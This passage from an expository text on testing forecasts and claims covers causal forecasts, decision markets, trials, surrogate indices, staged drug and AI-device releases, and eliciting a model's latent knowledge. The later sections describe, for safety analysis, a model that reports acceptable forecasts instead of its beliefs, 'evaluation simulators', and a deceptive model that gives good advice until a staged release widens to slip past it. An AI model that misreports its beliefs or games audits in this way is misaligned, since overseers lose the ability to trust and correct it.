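Neither set of cases settles the matter, because people remember the extremes. The record of accelerated approvals is a more useful starting point. Of the 46 cancer approvals, 20 were later shown to have a benefit, so someone might estimate that a similar drug has about a 43% chance of helping. The rule given earlier for acting before a check arrives gives different answers for different people. For a person who will die before the trial reports, waiting loses the whole benefit. If the possible harm is half as large as the possible gain, the threshold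 for acting is 33%, and the drug is worth trying. For healthy people, suppose waiting would lose only 30% of the benefit and the possible harm is as large as the possible gain. The threshold is then 77%, so they should wait.

Some of the delay is also avoidable. The last outcomes of the Penda trial were due by the end of July 2025, but the journal did not accept the paper until June 2026, when GPT-4o was already an old model. Researchers could have released the main result much earlier. A trial also withholds a tool only from its control group, and if a clinic network can train only half of its staff this year anyway, choosing that half at random does not delay anyone's treatment.

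## Testing policy claims when the alternative is never observed

A clinic network can give a tool to half its staff and compare their patients with everyone else's, but a government usually changes a policy for everybody at once, so it has no comparison group. In the policing example, let *Y*₁ be next year's robberies with the patrols and *Y*₀ the number without them. The model's forecast of a 10% fall is about the difference *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, and the city will observe only one of those two numbers.

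Unlike the war forecast, the policing forecast therefore never fully resolves, and nobody can score it directly.

### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a rise in robberies next year. People making decisions usually also need to know what would make the event more or less likely, as de Neufville argues in his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026).

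A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of a rise in robberies given that the council orders the patrols. A *causal forecast* gives the probability if someone imposes the patrols whatever the circumstances. Lee and colleagues write the conditional forecast as P(*Y* | *X*), the causal forecast as P(*Y* | do(*X*)), and the plain forecast, which assumes nothing about *X*, as P(*Y*). The conditional and causal forecasts differ when something else influences both the council's choice and the number of robberies.

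Suppose a gang feud in a neighbouring city has a 50% chance of spreading next year. If it spreads, robberies will probably rise, and an alarmed council will probably order patrols.

| | With patrols | Without patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the council chooses this if the feud spreads | 80% | 20% |
| Chance the council chooses this if it doesn't | 20% | 80% |
| Chance robberies rise if the feud spreads | 60% | 70% |
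| Chance robberies rise if it doesn't | 10% | 20% |
| **Conditional forecast of a rise** | **50%** | **30%** |
| **Causal forecast of a rise** | **35%** | **45%** |

If the council orders patrols, there is an 80% chance that the feud has spread, so the conditional forecast is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. The causal forecast instead uses the overall 50% chance that the feud has spread, which gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

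Both conditional forecasts are correct. Among many cities like this one, robberies would rise in 50% of those with patrols and 30% of those without. But a council that took the forecasts as advice would cancel the patrols, even though patrols lower the risk by ten percentage points whether or not the feud spreads.

Scoring the forecasts does not expose the mistake. When the council orders patrols for its usual reasons, a forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while the causal answer of 35% has a worse score of 0.2725. Choosing a forecaster by its record on conditional questions would therefore favour one that answers 50%, which misleads the council.

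Astral Codex Ten reports a possible remedy from experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, who point out that a causal forecast is a combination of conditional ones. The forecaster estimates the risk separately for each state of the feud, then averages the estimates, as in the table. Ten yes-or-no factors would require 1,024 estimates, far too many for a person but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor, and it can fail if the forecaster includes one that the patrols themselves change. For example, comparing only years with the same number of arrests would hide any effect that patrols have through arrests.

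AI systems may not be good even at ordinary conditional forecasts. The institute tested this around late 2025 and found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the questions. Its experts expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expected results from a new benchmark within a few months. Until then, the fact that a system matches superforecasters on plain questions is weak evidence about the quality of its policy advice.

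### Forecasts for options nobody chooses

A council comparing two policies gets a conditional forecast for each, but only the forecast for the policy it adopts can be checked against what happens. *Decision markets* have the same problem. As *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) explains, the organisers run one prediction market per option, use the prices to make the decision, and cancel all trades on the options not chosen.

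This gives traders a reason to lie. Suppose the market puts the chance of reducing robberies at 80% for patrols and 40% for better street lighting. A well-informed trader thinks the figure for patrols is right but knows the one for lighting should be 60%. If she corrects only the price of lighting, the council still chooses patrols and the market cancels her trades. If she also pushes the price of patrols down to 50%, the council chooses lighting. Her trades on patrols are cancelled, she profits on lighting, and the city gets the worse policy. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that some types of decision market always allow this kind of manipulation.

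*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a solution in which the decision is left partly to chance. The council gives every option some probability of being chosen, and the organisers scale up the payments for unlikely options, so that a trade on an option with a 5% chance pays 20 times as much. Traders then do best by being honest about every option. However, the council must occasionally carry out a policy it expects to be worse. Developers who trained a model on the results of its own advice would also lack results for rejected options, so the training would never penalise a wrong forecast about one.

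### Trials, phased roll-outs and natural experiments

In a randomised trial, the city picks half of its suitable streets at random for patrols and compares them with the other half. Because the choice is random, the feud cannot influence where the patrols go, so the conditional and causal forecasts are the same.

The comparison assumes that patrols on one street do not affect robberies on another. Suppose each half would have had 100 robberies without patrols, and the patrols move ten of them to the unpatrolled streets. Researchers will count 90 robberies on the patrolled streets and 110 on the others, an apparent fall of 18%, although the patrols prevented none. They can reduce this error by randomising whole districts, but a city has few districts, so the result will be noisier.

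In a *phased roll-out*, every district eventually gets patrols, but some get them earlier. This is easier to defend to residents than leaving half the city out, and the later districts serve as the comparison while they wait. If the city chooses the order at random, the roll-out is a kind of randomised trial. If it starts with the districts that just had their worst year, robberies there will probably fall even if the patrols have no effect, because part of a very bad year is usually bad luck.

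When the order of the roll-out is not random, researchers often use *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the later districts from the change in the earlier ones. They must assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, and the answer can depend on whether that means the same number or the same percentage. Suppose robberies fall from 100 to 85 in an early district and from 50 to 45 in a late one. If both would have fallen by five robberies without the patrols, the patrols prevented ten, or about 11% of the expected 95. If both would have fallen by 10%, the patrols prevented five, or about 6% of the expected 90. The first estimate supports the model's forecast, while the second is about half the forecast. Once the last district gets patrols, there is also no district left for comparison, so the roll-out cannot show how long the effect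 lasts.

In a *natural experiment*, some outside event decides who gets the policy. After a terrorist attack on the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell on those blocks, with no clear effect one or two blocks away. Their conclusion that police presence reduced theft assumes that the attack did not also reduce it in some other way, such as by making drivers avoid parking near possible targets.

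When there is no comparison group, researchers sometimes estimate the missing outcome from earlier trends. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this to score forecasts about five policy changes at Weibo Annotations, a Chinese crowdsourced fact-checking service. A statistical model, fitted to data from before each change, estimates what activity would have been without the change. The researchers label the outcome an increase or decrease if actual activity differs from that estimate by more than 20%. They give the same 40 questions to AI models and 12 people.

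The answer key for such a test is itself a forecast. If another event coincided with a policy, the key includes that event's effect in the policy's, and a forecaster who correctly predicted that the policy would have no effect loses points. The researchers also set the 20% threshold after seeing how many questions would fall into each category. The 40 questions cover only five policies, so the scores are weak evidence about policies in general.

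### The surrogate index

Even a well-run trial can take years if the important effects come late. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, address this by combining several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one. The method has three steps:

1. In older data that include both, estimate how the long-term outcome depends on the short-term ones and on people's background.
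2. Use that relationship to predict a long-term outcome for everyone in the new trial. The prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. Compare the average index of the people who got the treatment with that of the people who didn't.

Here is an invented example for a job training programme.

| Quarters in work, out of the first six | Share in work years later (older data) | Trial: without training | Trial: with training |
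|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% of people | 40% of people |
| 1 to 3 | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 to 6 | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| **Average index** | | **37.5%** | **42.5%** |

The estimated long-term effect is five percentage points, and nobody had to wait for it.

Researchers followed participants in GAIN, a job training programme in California, for nine years. Athey and colleagues show that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The standard error of this estimate was also 35% lower than that of an estimate from the full nine years of data, which would need about 2.4 times as many participants to match it. It is lower because the estimate ignores variation in later employment that is unrelated to the early quarters. According to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, employment in a single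 quarter did not work well because it misses how people move in and out of work.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The treatment in the trial must be as good as randomly assigned. The short-term outcomes must capture the treatment's whole effect on the long-term outcome, as a valid medical surrogate does. The relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the older data as in the trial. Using several short-term outcomes makes the second assumption more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, schooling may raise earnings through social skills that no test measured.

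Hidden causes can also bias the index. Motivated people tend to find work early and to keep it, so early work predicts later work partly because both reflect motivation. A programme that pushes people into early jobs without increasing their motivation will have less effect than the index predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this kind of confounding can make the index overestimate a long-term effect or even give it the wrong sign. For example, a change to an online service might increase use this week but drive customers away over the year.

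The lower standard error does not account for errors like these. The best test is to wait for the actual outcomes and compare them with the estimates. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this for revenue over 18 months and found that, after the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Opportunity Insights, Chetty's research group, hopes to build a public library of indices from past experiments, which would let others reuse the ones that have passed this test.

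For the patrols, the council could use records from other cities to predict a year of robberies from three months of robberies, emergency calls and arrests. But in those records, fewer calls probably meant less crime. With an officer on the corner, residents may speak to the officer instead of calling, which would wrongly lower the predicted number of robberies. Online companies sometimes use a cruder method, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate". They use the short-term effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as their estimate of the long-term effect on the same measure. The council could likewise multiply the first quarter's fall in robberies by four, but this would overstate the year's fall if robbers adapt.

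### Models that predict experiments

Researchers can test a model's causal forecasts by asking it what a planned experiment will find, then comparing its answer with the result. Repeating this over many experiments builds a track record for causal forecasts like the one the council wants to use.

Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the messages and questions in past survey experiments. Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* (2025) reports that the predicted effects of 476 treatments had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and that the model was as accurate as human experts. It did equally well on studies published after its training, so its accuracy did not come only from results in its training data.

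The final version appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, with 70 experiments and almost 120,000 participants. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, emphasises that GPT-4 ranked treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation does not detect this error, because forecasts that were all double the real effects would still have a correlation of 1. Combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. According to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, people's forecasts also exaggerated the effects, and GPT-4 was much less accurate on 15 large studies that included field experiments.

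A gap in accuracy between survey and field experiments is to be expected. A survey experiment records what people answer just after reading a message, and researchers can give the model the same message. A field experiment records what people do over weeks or months, under local conditions that a description may leave out. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Those experiments came from well-known economics research, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

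Predicting where a treatment works is harder than predicting whether it works. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 took the place of the participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A council that wants to know whether another city's policy will work locally needs to predict an interaction, because the policy's effect may depend on the city.

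The best evidence on current models comes from Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). She gave models the plans that researchers had registered before running their experiments, and used only results that first became public after each model's stated training cutoff. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of the outcome between people.

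| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.040 |

The errors look tiny partly because most effects in economics are small. Square roots give a typical error of about 0.15 for Astra and a typical effect of about 0.20, so the error was almost three-quarters as large as the effect. Some of that error came from chance variation in the experiments. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this variation, the error was still about 60% of the typical effect. Astra was clearly better than the simple rules, but its error was too large for a council to treat its figure as a measurement.

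The models' estimates of their uncertainty were more trustworthy. They gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the actual share was between 75% and 83%. Wider ranges also went with larger errors. This is much better than the overconfidence on expert questions described earlier, and it suggests that the ranges could help decide whether to run a trial. If a model's whole range for the patrols is above the fall needed to break even, a trial is less urgent. If the range includes that point, the trial could change the decision.

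It is unclear how far this record extends. Vivalt could match only about a tenth of her initial 14,103 questions closely enough to a usable result, and she warns that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. Of the 39 papers she started with, 37 used randomisation. The other two used difference-in-differences to study school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Governments rarely randomise their largest policies, so a record built on trials contains few of them. In the Stanford article, Hewitt advises asking whether a new use is close enough to the ones researchers have validated, and in 2025 he thought it usually was not.

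### Forecasts that change what they predict

A prediction about people can change the outcome it predicts, because people may read it and respond. Researchers call such predictions *performative*. *Carroll Mechanisms* gives the example of voters who respond to predictions about an election.

Suppose a street has a 40% chance of a robbery this month if nobody publishes a forecast. If the city publishes one, shopkeepers take precautions in proportion to the forecast risk, so a forecast of *p* lowers the true probability to 0.40 − 0.5*p*. Publishing 40% reduces the risk to 20%, and the forecast looks far too high even though it was right when the forecaster made it. The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is about 27%, the solution to *p* = 0.40 − 0.5*p*. But that figure understates the danger to a shopkeeper who takes no precautions because everyone else has.

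Some forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose that publishing a 30% chance that a bank will fail keeps its depositors calm, and the true chance stays at 30%. Publishing a 95% chance instead starts a run, and the true chance becomes 95%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for the first and 0.05 for the second. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would score better by publishing the 95% forecast and causing the run. This is one reason Byrnes thought a system would be safer if it did not model the effects of its own outputs.

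The policing forecast could also fulfil itself by changing how crimes are recorded. If police managers know that the council expects a 10% fall, they may record borderline robberies as thefts. The survey of residents suggested earlier would help to detect this. The city could also seal the forecasts for a random half of the streets and publish the rest. The sealed half would show how accurate the model is when nobody reacts to its forecasts, and the difference between the halves would show the effect of publication.

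### What the city can never find out

Suppose the city runs a good trial and finds that robberies fell by 12%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 22%. It no longer has to rely on the model for evidence that the patrols work. It still cannot confirm the figure of 10%, because 5% also fits the result. Telling 5% from 10% takes about four times as much data as telling 10% from zero, which the city could get by including more streets in the trial.

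Even a very large trial would leave some questions open, such as how many shops the patrols protected and how many they harmed. Suppose 50% of shops on the unpatrolled streets are robbed during the year and 45% on the patrolled ones. The patrols may have protected 5% of shops and harmed none. Or they may have protected 20% and caused robberies at another 15%, perhaps by driving robbers from the pavement into the shops. The trial can't distinguish these cases, because each shop spends the year either with patrols or without them. Comparing kinds of shop can narrow the possibilities, but the owner of a particular shop can never check whether the patrols prevented a robbery there.

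The trial also measures the effect of patrolling half the streets, in one year, when robbers could still move elsewhere. If the council then extends patrols to every suitable street, it removes the comparison group and changes the robbers' options. It has to assume that the effect will carry over, and it cannot check this from the next year's robbery count.

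## Acting on a claim in stages

The council could extend the patrols to a few streets at a time, compare them with streets still waiting, and withdraw the patrols if they stopped working. This is a *staged release*, which means acting on a claim for a few people or cases first and widening only as results arrive. Unlike a phased roll-out, it can end at any stage.

### Why a small start needs less assurance

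In the running example, acting on a true claim gains 100 and acting on a false one loses 400, so acting on every case at once is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 80% likely to be true. Suppose people act on 5% of the cases first, and the results reliably show whether the claim is true. If it is false, they stop after losing 20. If it is true, they have gained 5 and can act on the other 95% of cases. If the delay reduces the remaining gain by 30%, they gain another 66.5. The expected value is 71.5*p* − 20(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the claim is true. This is positive when *p* is above 0.22. Acting on every case at once is better only when *p* is above 0.93.

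A smaller first stage reduces the gain as much as the loss, so size alone would leave the threshold at 0.80. The threshold falls because people can stop before they risk the other 95%. If the first stage has only 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the threshold rises from 0.22 to 0.40. If the first stage reveals nothing, the threshold returns to 0.80.

### Harm before detection

The harm that a mistaken action does before anyone notices is

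harm = rate of harm × people exposed per month × months until detection

Suppose clinics give a preventive drug to people with a high level of the blood protein. Unknown to them, the drug injures 1% of patients six months after treatment, and doctors need to see about five injuries before they suspect it. If the clinics treat 500 people a month, the first month's patients will include five who are injured. By the time those five injuries have appeared, the clinics will have treated 3,500 people, and the drug will injure 35 of them in total.

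If the clinics treat only 50 people a month, detecting the same five injuries takes ten months of treatment plus the six-month wait. By then they will have treated 800 people and injured eight. Treating 90% fewer people each month therefore cuts the harm by only 77%, because it also slows detection.

Clinics can detect injuries sooner in other ways. If a blood test showed the injury after one month instead of six, the clinics treating 500 people a month would injure ten people instead of 35. Pooling reports from many clinics also helps, because a clinic that sees only one injury may take it for a coincidence. To reduce the rate of harm, clinics can start with a low dose or leave out the frailest patients, but then the first stage provides little evidence about higher doses or frail patients.

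### When 10,000 people are not enough

Suppose 10,000 people take the drug and none suffers serious harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 300 per million, so up to 3,000 people could be harmed if ten million take it.

The case of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield was similar to this example. In trials before its approval in 1998, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of 4,633 on placebo. Chance could easily explain the difference. American health officials suspended the vaccine in July 1999 after doctors reported more cases, and later estimates put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants. The developers of the next vaccine tested it in a trial of about 70,000 infants.

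A large first stage doesn't help if the harm takes longer to appear than the stage lasts. Suppose clinics give a drug to 1,000 people, then 10,000, 100,000 and a million, in six-month stages, and the drug causes an injury that appears after three years. All four stages will finish before anyone shows the injury. If 1% of patients eventually suffer it, about 11,000 people will already be on course for it. Some harms take longer to appear than any practical series of stages would last. Doctors gave the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women for about three decades before researchers found in 1971 that it could cause a rare cancer in their daughters, usually in their teens or twenties.

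### Designing the stages

The organisers first choose the size of the first stage. By the rule of three, they need about 3*N* people to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in *N*. If the harm is real, they should expect about three people in a stage of that size to suffer it, however rare it is. The rule works only for harms that doctors can recognise as caused by the drug. For a common event such as a heart attack, the organisers need a comparison group. By the formula given earlier, detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.5% would take about 7,700 people in each group. If the extra 0.5% instead had an injury that was clearly caused by the drug, 600 patients would be enough to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case.

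Smaller steps also put fewer people at risk. If *n* people show no harm, the next stage could still harm up to 3 people in every *n*. That is up to about 30 people if the stage is ten times as large, and about six if it is twice as large.

The organisers must also choose an early sign of the harms they fear, a measure of the benefit, and a way to find people who drop out, since injured patients may go to a different hospital.

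People acting on a claim in stages should set the stopping rule before the results arrive. Suppose a clinic can tolerate an injury rate of 0.5% and wants to detect a rate of 3%. With 300 patients, it would expect 1.5 injuries at the lower rate and nine at the higher one. If it stops at five or more injuries, it will stop by mistake about 2% of the time at the lower rate and correctly about 95% of the time at the higher one.

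The person who decides whether to act on a claim more widely should have nothing to gain from doing so. Large medical trials usually have an independent committee that sees the results while the researchers do not. Such a committee ended CAST's test of the two heartbeat drugs early. The police department could advise on extending the patrols, but the council would do better to leave the decision to someone who didn't propose the patrols.

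Finally, the organisers should ask whether stopping would undo the action. The council can withdraw patrols in a day, but a surgeon can't put back an organ. Switching off software may not undo its effects on the people who used it. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors detected a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22% after the doctors began using AI in others. The study was observational, so the AI may not be the cause, but a hospital that switches off such a tool should check that its doctors still perform as well as they did before using it.

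### Looking at the data more than once

In a staged release, people look at the results repeatedly, and each look is another chance for a false alarm. If a treatment has no effect and researchers test it at the 5% level every time they look, the chance of at least one significant result is 8% with two equally spaced looks, 14% with five and 25% with twenty. If they keep looking indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

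One solution is a *group-sequential* design, in which researchers decide in advance when to look at the data and require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed the best-known version in 1979. At look *k* of *K*, the difference must exceed *C*√(*K*/*k*) standard errors, where *C* is about 2.04 for five looks and an overall false alarm rate of 5%.

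| Look | Share of the data | Standard errors needed | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The researchers can stop early only for an overwhelming result, and the final threshold is barely higher than the usual 1.96. They therefore need only about 3% more patients than a trial with one look to keep the same power. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit.

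The original method requires a fixed schedule for looking at the data. David DeMets and Gordon Lan later let researchers change the timing, but researchers still have to decide in advance how much data to collect in total. A hospital may monitor an AI tool with no planned end date, so it needs a test that stays valid however often the hospital looks at the data.

*Always-valid tests* provide this, and many of them use *e-values*. An e-value is a measure of evidence that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. You can think of it as the winnings from a bet against that hypothesis. Suppose a clinic will tolerate an injury rate of up to 1% but fears the true rate is 3%. It starts with an imaginary $1. After each patient, it multiplies its money by 3 (0.03/0.01) if the patient is injured and by about 0.98 (0.97/0.99) if not. If the true rate is 1% or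 less, the clinic can't expect to make money. A theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939 then implies that its chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

The clinic can therefore check the balance after every patient and stop when it reaches $20, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. Five injuries among the first 100 patients would bring the balance to about $35, and four would leave it at about $11. If the true injury rate is 3%, the clinic will stop after roughly 250 patients on average, with seven or eight injured.

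This protection against false alarms doesn't guarantee that the clinic will detect harm. If the true injury rate is 1.5%, the bet tends to lose money and the clinic will probably never stop. The clinic can reduce this problem by splitting the first dollar among bets on several rates. Always-valid tests also usually need more data than a group-sequential trial with a planned end.

### Drug trials as a staged release

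Drug development is the most familiar example of staged release. The sizes in the table below are typical, and the last column applies the rule of three to the largest number in each row.

| Phase | People | Main question | Rate still possible if nobody suffers a given harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100, often healthy | What dose is safe? | 3% |
| II | Up to about 300 patients | Does it seem to work? | 1% |
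| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Is it better than the alternative? | 0.1% |
| IV | Everyone who takes it after approval | What did the trials miss? | 3 per million, after a million people |

Drug developers need stages even within a trial phase. In March 2006, researchers in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart. All six became critically ill. The first symptoms appeared within about 90 minutes, so waiting a few hours after the first dose would have spared the other five. Researchers testing a new kind of drug now usually treat one person first and wait before treating the others.

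Phase IV includes by far the most people, but its evidence is often the weakest because most of it comes from doctors' reports and medical records, with no randomised comparison group.

### Rules for AI medical devices

Unlike a drug's molecule, which stays the same after approval, the software in an AI medical device may change every few months. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets manufacturers get permission for changes in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. The manufacturer therefore commits to the tests before knowing their results. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Other changes may still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical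 Devices*, 2025).

The FDA's rules for the rest of a device's life are less settled. The agency published draft guidance on this in January 2025 and still hadn't finalised it in October 2026, when it made doing so a priority for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

Generative AI is harder to test before release because users can ask it almost anything. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that use it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The agency would judge risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

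The paper's suggestions include *shadow deployment*, in which a device runs in a working clinic without affecting anyone's care. This can't show how doctors or patients would respond to the device. After authorisation, manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests and have clinicians review samples of the output. Both can catch wrong answers sooner, but neither measures whether patients get healthier. It is therefore reasonable to accept more uncertainty at the start for harms that this monitoring would reveal quickly, but much less reasonable for harms that take longer to appear.

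Many of these devices also depend on a general-purpose model from another company, which may update it at any time. After an update, the results of earlier stages may no longer apply. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and invites comments until October 19, 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, and that formal policy could be months or years away.

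The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after sale. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk, and Taylor Wessing notes that manufacturers will have to follow these rules as well as the existing ones for medical devices. According to the law firm CMS, the rules will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned.

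The United Kingdom is still deciding how to regulate AI. A commission advising the government concluded in September 2026 that current approaches mostly suit products that change little and are easier to assess at one point in time, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission recommended regulation that covers a product's whole life.

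### How a staged release can mislead

Some harms appear only at scale. Suppose a screening tool refers 5% of people for a scan. A pilot with 1,000 people a month adds 50 scans, which the local hospitals can handle. Screening 100,000 people a month adds 5,000, and patients with urgent symptoms may have to wait. Organisers can detect some of these effects by including everyone in one town instead of a few people in every town. In a similar study in France, Bruno Crépon and colleagues randomly varied the share of eligible jobseekers in each area who got job counselling. They found that some of the jobs participants gained would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers.

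The people in later stages may also differ from those in earlier ones. The first hospitals to try a tool often have the most enthusiastic staff and the best records. Even within one hospital, the mix of patients changes over time. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients so much that the model was giving false alarms.

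Without a suitable comparison group, a common harm can go unrecognised for years. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, went on the market in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks with it than with another painkiller, naproxen, but the manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen was protecting patients. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug accounted for the difference. In 2004 a placebo-controlled trial found heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib and 26 of 1,299 on placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug.

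People often face pressure to widen use before the results are in, especially when a competitor is moving faster or patients are asking for the treatment. They can then easily mistake an absence of bad news for a good result. One safeguard is to make permission expire unless the evidence arrives. Another is to start the next study before widening use. Since the end of 2022, American law has let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

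A deceptive model could get past the stages much as it could get past a random audit, by giving good advice until the release is wide. More careful early stages wouldn't fix this.

### When the first use cannot be undone

Staging can limit harm even when the harm is irreversible. The TGN1412 researchers could not have undone the first volunteer's reaction, but they could have protected the other five by waiting to dose them. Staging fails when even the smallest first use can cause the full harm. This may be true of releasing a self-spreading genetic change into a wild mosquito population, because nobody can limit it to 5% of the mosquitoes. Publishing instructions for a dangerous weapon is another example.

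Sometimes people can find a smaller action that serves part of the same purpose. Researchers can study the mosquitoes in sealed cages, although cages leave out most of what matters in the wild. If the ministry believes the forecast of war, it can stock supplies and plan an evacuation, and it can reverse both if the danger passes. But it can't try a pre-emptive attack on a small scale to test the forecast, so all of its assurance has to come from evidence it gets beforehand.

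## Reading internals to learn what the model believes

The ministry could get one kind of evidence beforehand from inside the model. Suppose the model's computation points to a 40% chance of war, but people rejected alarming forecasts during its training, so it answers 15%. If researchers could read the 40% from its activations, they would find the mismatch without waiting five years.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to report what it believes instead of what its overseers would accept. Reading the model's internals could show whether its report matches its belief, but not whether the belief is right.

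### What counts as a belief

It isn't obvious what it means for a model to believe something. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, say that a model believes a statement if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a search result.
- The model makes the statement once researchers remove some pressure to deny it, and nothing else pushes it towards that answer.
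- The model did well in training that required it to take the statement as true.

These conditions are hard to apply to the war forecast. No document states whether war will come, and no training has required the model to get that answer right. The ministry could ask the question with and without a remark that the minister expects peace. But if training has taught the model to give acceptable answers everywhere, the ministry can't remove that pressure by changing the question.

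### Why correct feedback may not produce honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematically the problem that the SmartVault illustrates. It calls an answer *truthful* if it is right, and *honest* if it is the one the model considers most probable. It uses *causal influence diagrams* to describe training. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and the model's decisions and rewards appear alongside events in the world.

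In the first example, a model answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have the same readings, so they can reward correct answers about rainfall. Nobody has a reading for sunshine, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to the readings it affects but none from sunshine to the reward.

Friedl and colleagues first prove that if a model has enough information to work out the right answer and is capable enough to do so, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. In that case, rewarding correct answers makes honesty the best strategy in training. This condition often fails for forecasts. A model that thinks war is 15% likely would honestly answer "no" if asked whether war will break out, and that answer would be false if war did break out.

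Questions that people can't check pose a harder problem. Suppose developers train a model to judge code, using an engineer's verdicts as the correct answers. Even if every verdict in training is right, a model that predicts the engineer's verdict gets the same reward as one that reports whether the code works. The two differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call the model that predicts the verdict an *evaluation simulator*, a more general version of the human simulator.

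They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns the highest possible reward will be an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The paper's title is stronger than its result. The proof doesn't show how likely a simulator is, and it covers only training methods that treat models with the same reward alike. Some other feature of training might make an honest model more likely, or developers might use the model's internals to reject a simulator.

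Finding a feature that reliably favours honesty has been difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator gives different answers for a real diamond and a faked picture of one, while a human simulator gives the same answer for both. But a simulator could earn the same reward by choosing at random among the possibilities a person would consider plausible.

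### Training a probe

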